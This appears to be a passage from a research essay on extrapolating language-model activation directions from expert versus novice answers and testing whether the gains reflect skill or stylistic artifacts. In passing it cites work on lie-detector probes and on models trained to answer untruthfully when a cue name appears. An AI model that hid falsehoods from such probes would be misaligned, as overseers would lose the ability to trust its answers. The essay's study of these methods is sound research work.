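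Matching expert and novice answers controls only for features that someone has measured, and it changes which answers remain in the sample. Expert answers as short as novice ones may come from the easiest questions, so a length-matched direction could lose the skill that matters on hard ones. In forecasting, useful habits of reasoning were strongly correlated with word count, so matching for length would discard much of that reasoning.

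A gain from pairs matched on correctness isn't always stylistic either, because two solutions can reach the same final answer even when only one uses sound reasoning. That may be why Lee and colleagues' pairs of correct solutions improved their student.

Writing new pairs gives more control than searching for matches among existing answers. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) finds directions for personality traits using 200 pairs of sentences per trait, matched for length, topic and sentence structure. For expertise, someone could rewrite each expert answer in a novice's style and each novice answer in an expert's, keeping the content unchanged. A language model could do this cheaply but would add its own stylistic patterns to the text. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes and treats differences in their training data as more important than differences in design,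 so improving the pairs would probably help more than building a more elaborate probe.

### Comparing directions from different experts and novices

If a direction represents skill, different groups of experts and novices should produce similar directions. Researchers could find one direction from doctors and students, another from experienced and new tutors, and a third from good and bad forecasters, then test each one, unchanged, on the other groups' questions. This comparison assumes that the groups share skill but not artifacts.

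Similarity between the directions can't confirm this assumption. Suppose each direction is the sum of three perpendicular parts of equal length: skill, an artifact that both groups of experts share, and something unique to that direction. Their cosine similarity is 2/3. It is still 2/3 if the skill part is absent and the shared artifact has twice the squared length. Comparing directions, like pooling answers from many models, weakens habits specific to one source but keeps those that all experts share.

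Dissimilarity between directions is also hard to interpret. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that many geometrically different directions change a model's behaviour in the same way. Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarity explained only 56% of the variation in how well truth probes transferred between datasets, while a version that gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary more explained 98%. Testing each direction on the other groups' questions avoids much of this difficulty because it compares the directions' effects on answers instead of their angles.

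The most informative test would compare groups with opposite artifacts. Expert forecasters wrote more than untrained people, while pathologists used fewer reasoning words than students. If a direction derived from the forecasters also improved diagnoses without lengthening them, a general preference for long answers would be a poor explanation. The test can still reject a useful direction, since skill at forecasting may have little in common with skill at diagnosis.

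The size of the difference between two groups is a poor guide to which direction to trust. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between how far apart the contrasted examples were and how well the resulting direction worked.

### Removing known artifacts

If researchers already suspect an artifact, they can remove it from the direction and repeat the sweep. They first find the artifact's own direction, as Fein and colleagues did for length in reward models. If g is the expert-minus-novice direction and u is the artifact direction scaled to length 1, the remainder is:

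g_rest = g − (g · u) u

Subtracting g's component along the artifact direction u leaves a remainder with no component along u. If extrapolating along the remainder raises accuracy as before while the artifact stops growing, that artifact wasn't responsible for the gain. The remainder is shorter than g, so a fair comparison should either rescale it to g's length or compare it with a copy of g that has had a random component of the same size removed.

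A small component of a direction can produce most of an effect. Gao and colleagues isolated the part of their directions that changes the model's preference among option letters. It made up 15.4% of the squared length but produced 96.3% of the effect on the letters by itself. Researchers who saw only how little removing this part changed the direction might wrongly conclude that the part didn't matter.

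If the gain disappears when an artifact direction is removed, the result is ambiguous because skill and the artifact may overlap. Suppose g is a unit vector pointing purely toward skill, and its cosine with the length direction u is 0.6. Removing u from g leaves 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 of the push toward skill, so more than a third of the useful push is lost. A gain that survives is stronger evidence of skill, but only against the artifact that was removed. Work on correcting reward models has found that suppressing one feature can strengthen another, so the repeated sweep should measure every artifact again.

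### Moving to questions that no expert can check

All these tests need verified answers, at least for grading the results, but extrapolation would be most valuable on questions without them. Using a tested direction on those questions assumes that it relates to correctness in the same way as it did on the test questions.

The style-driven model shows what happens if that assumption is false. On its test questions, answers with jargon were right more often than plain ones. On questions beyond the experts' knowledge, technical terms might come from a popular but mistaken theory. Suppose experts still use jargon half the time on those questions, but their jargon answers are right 40% of the time and their plain answers 60%. The same extrapolation then lowers accuracy from 50% at w = 1 to 44% at w = 2 and 41% at w = 3, while accuracy on the test questions rises from 70% to 78.8%.

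A direction can score perfectly on checkable questions and still be an artifact. In another of Jayabahu's experiments, two probes each identified the secret bit with 100% accuracy in conversations with an ally. In conversations with a rival, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080, so testing only on ally conversations would not have shown which probe to trust.

Some earlier results are more encouraging. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) studied models that answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and untruthfully when the name is "Bob", so the names work much like labeler tags. Probes trained only on easy questions with Alice's name still largely recovered the truth on hard questions with Bob's. Leaving hard questions out of the training data reduced the probes' performance only slightly.

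Hard questions can require a different kind of computation from easy ones. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe to recognise true statements about how many of two listed cities are in a given country. On lists of five cities, its AUROC was only 0.57. A probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82, so the information needed for the harder task was present, but training on the easier task led to the wrong direction. The model could apparently judge two cities by comparing them directly, without counting.

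Distracting features make the transfer even less reliable. Canavan and colleagues took pairs of right and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems and altered one of each pair at random, so the alteration was unrelated to correctness. They tested methods that had either no labels or labels only from a much easier task. When the alteration was a character agreeing with the solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

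Canavan and colleagues also tested the methods on a mixture of mathematics solutions and political value judgments. The methods were about as confident on the value judgments, which have no definite answer, as on the mathematics. High confidence outside the tested range is therefore weak evidence that the direction still works there.

Researchers can partly test how a direction will transfer to questions without known answers by hiding answers they already have. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes a task on which pretrained models do much better than people. Five annotators labeled it with perfect consistency but were right only 60% of the time on test questions. A researcher could find a direction using only such people's labels, extrapolate past the best of them, and then check the results against the answer key. Forecasting allows a similar test, because nobody can check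 forecasts when they are made, but events later settle many of the questions.

Dividing the verified questions by how often experts get them right would also help. If the gain at w = 2 is 6 points on the easiest questions, 3 on harder ones and −2 on the hardest, using the direction on questions too hard for experts would be reckless. Even a gain that holds steady across difficulty levels leaves some risk, because questions with answer keys aren't a random sample of hard questions. Someone found a way to settle them, and the questions that remain open may be the ones on which experts' habits of thought mislead them.
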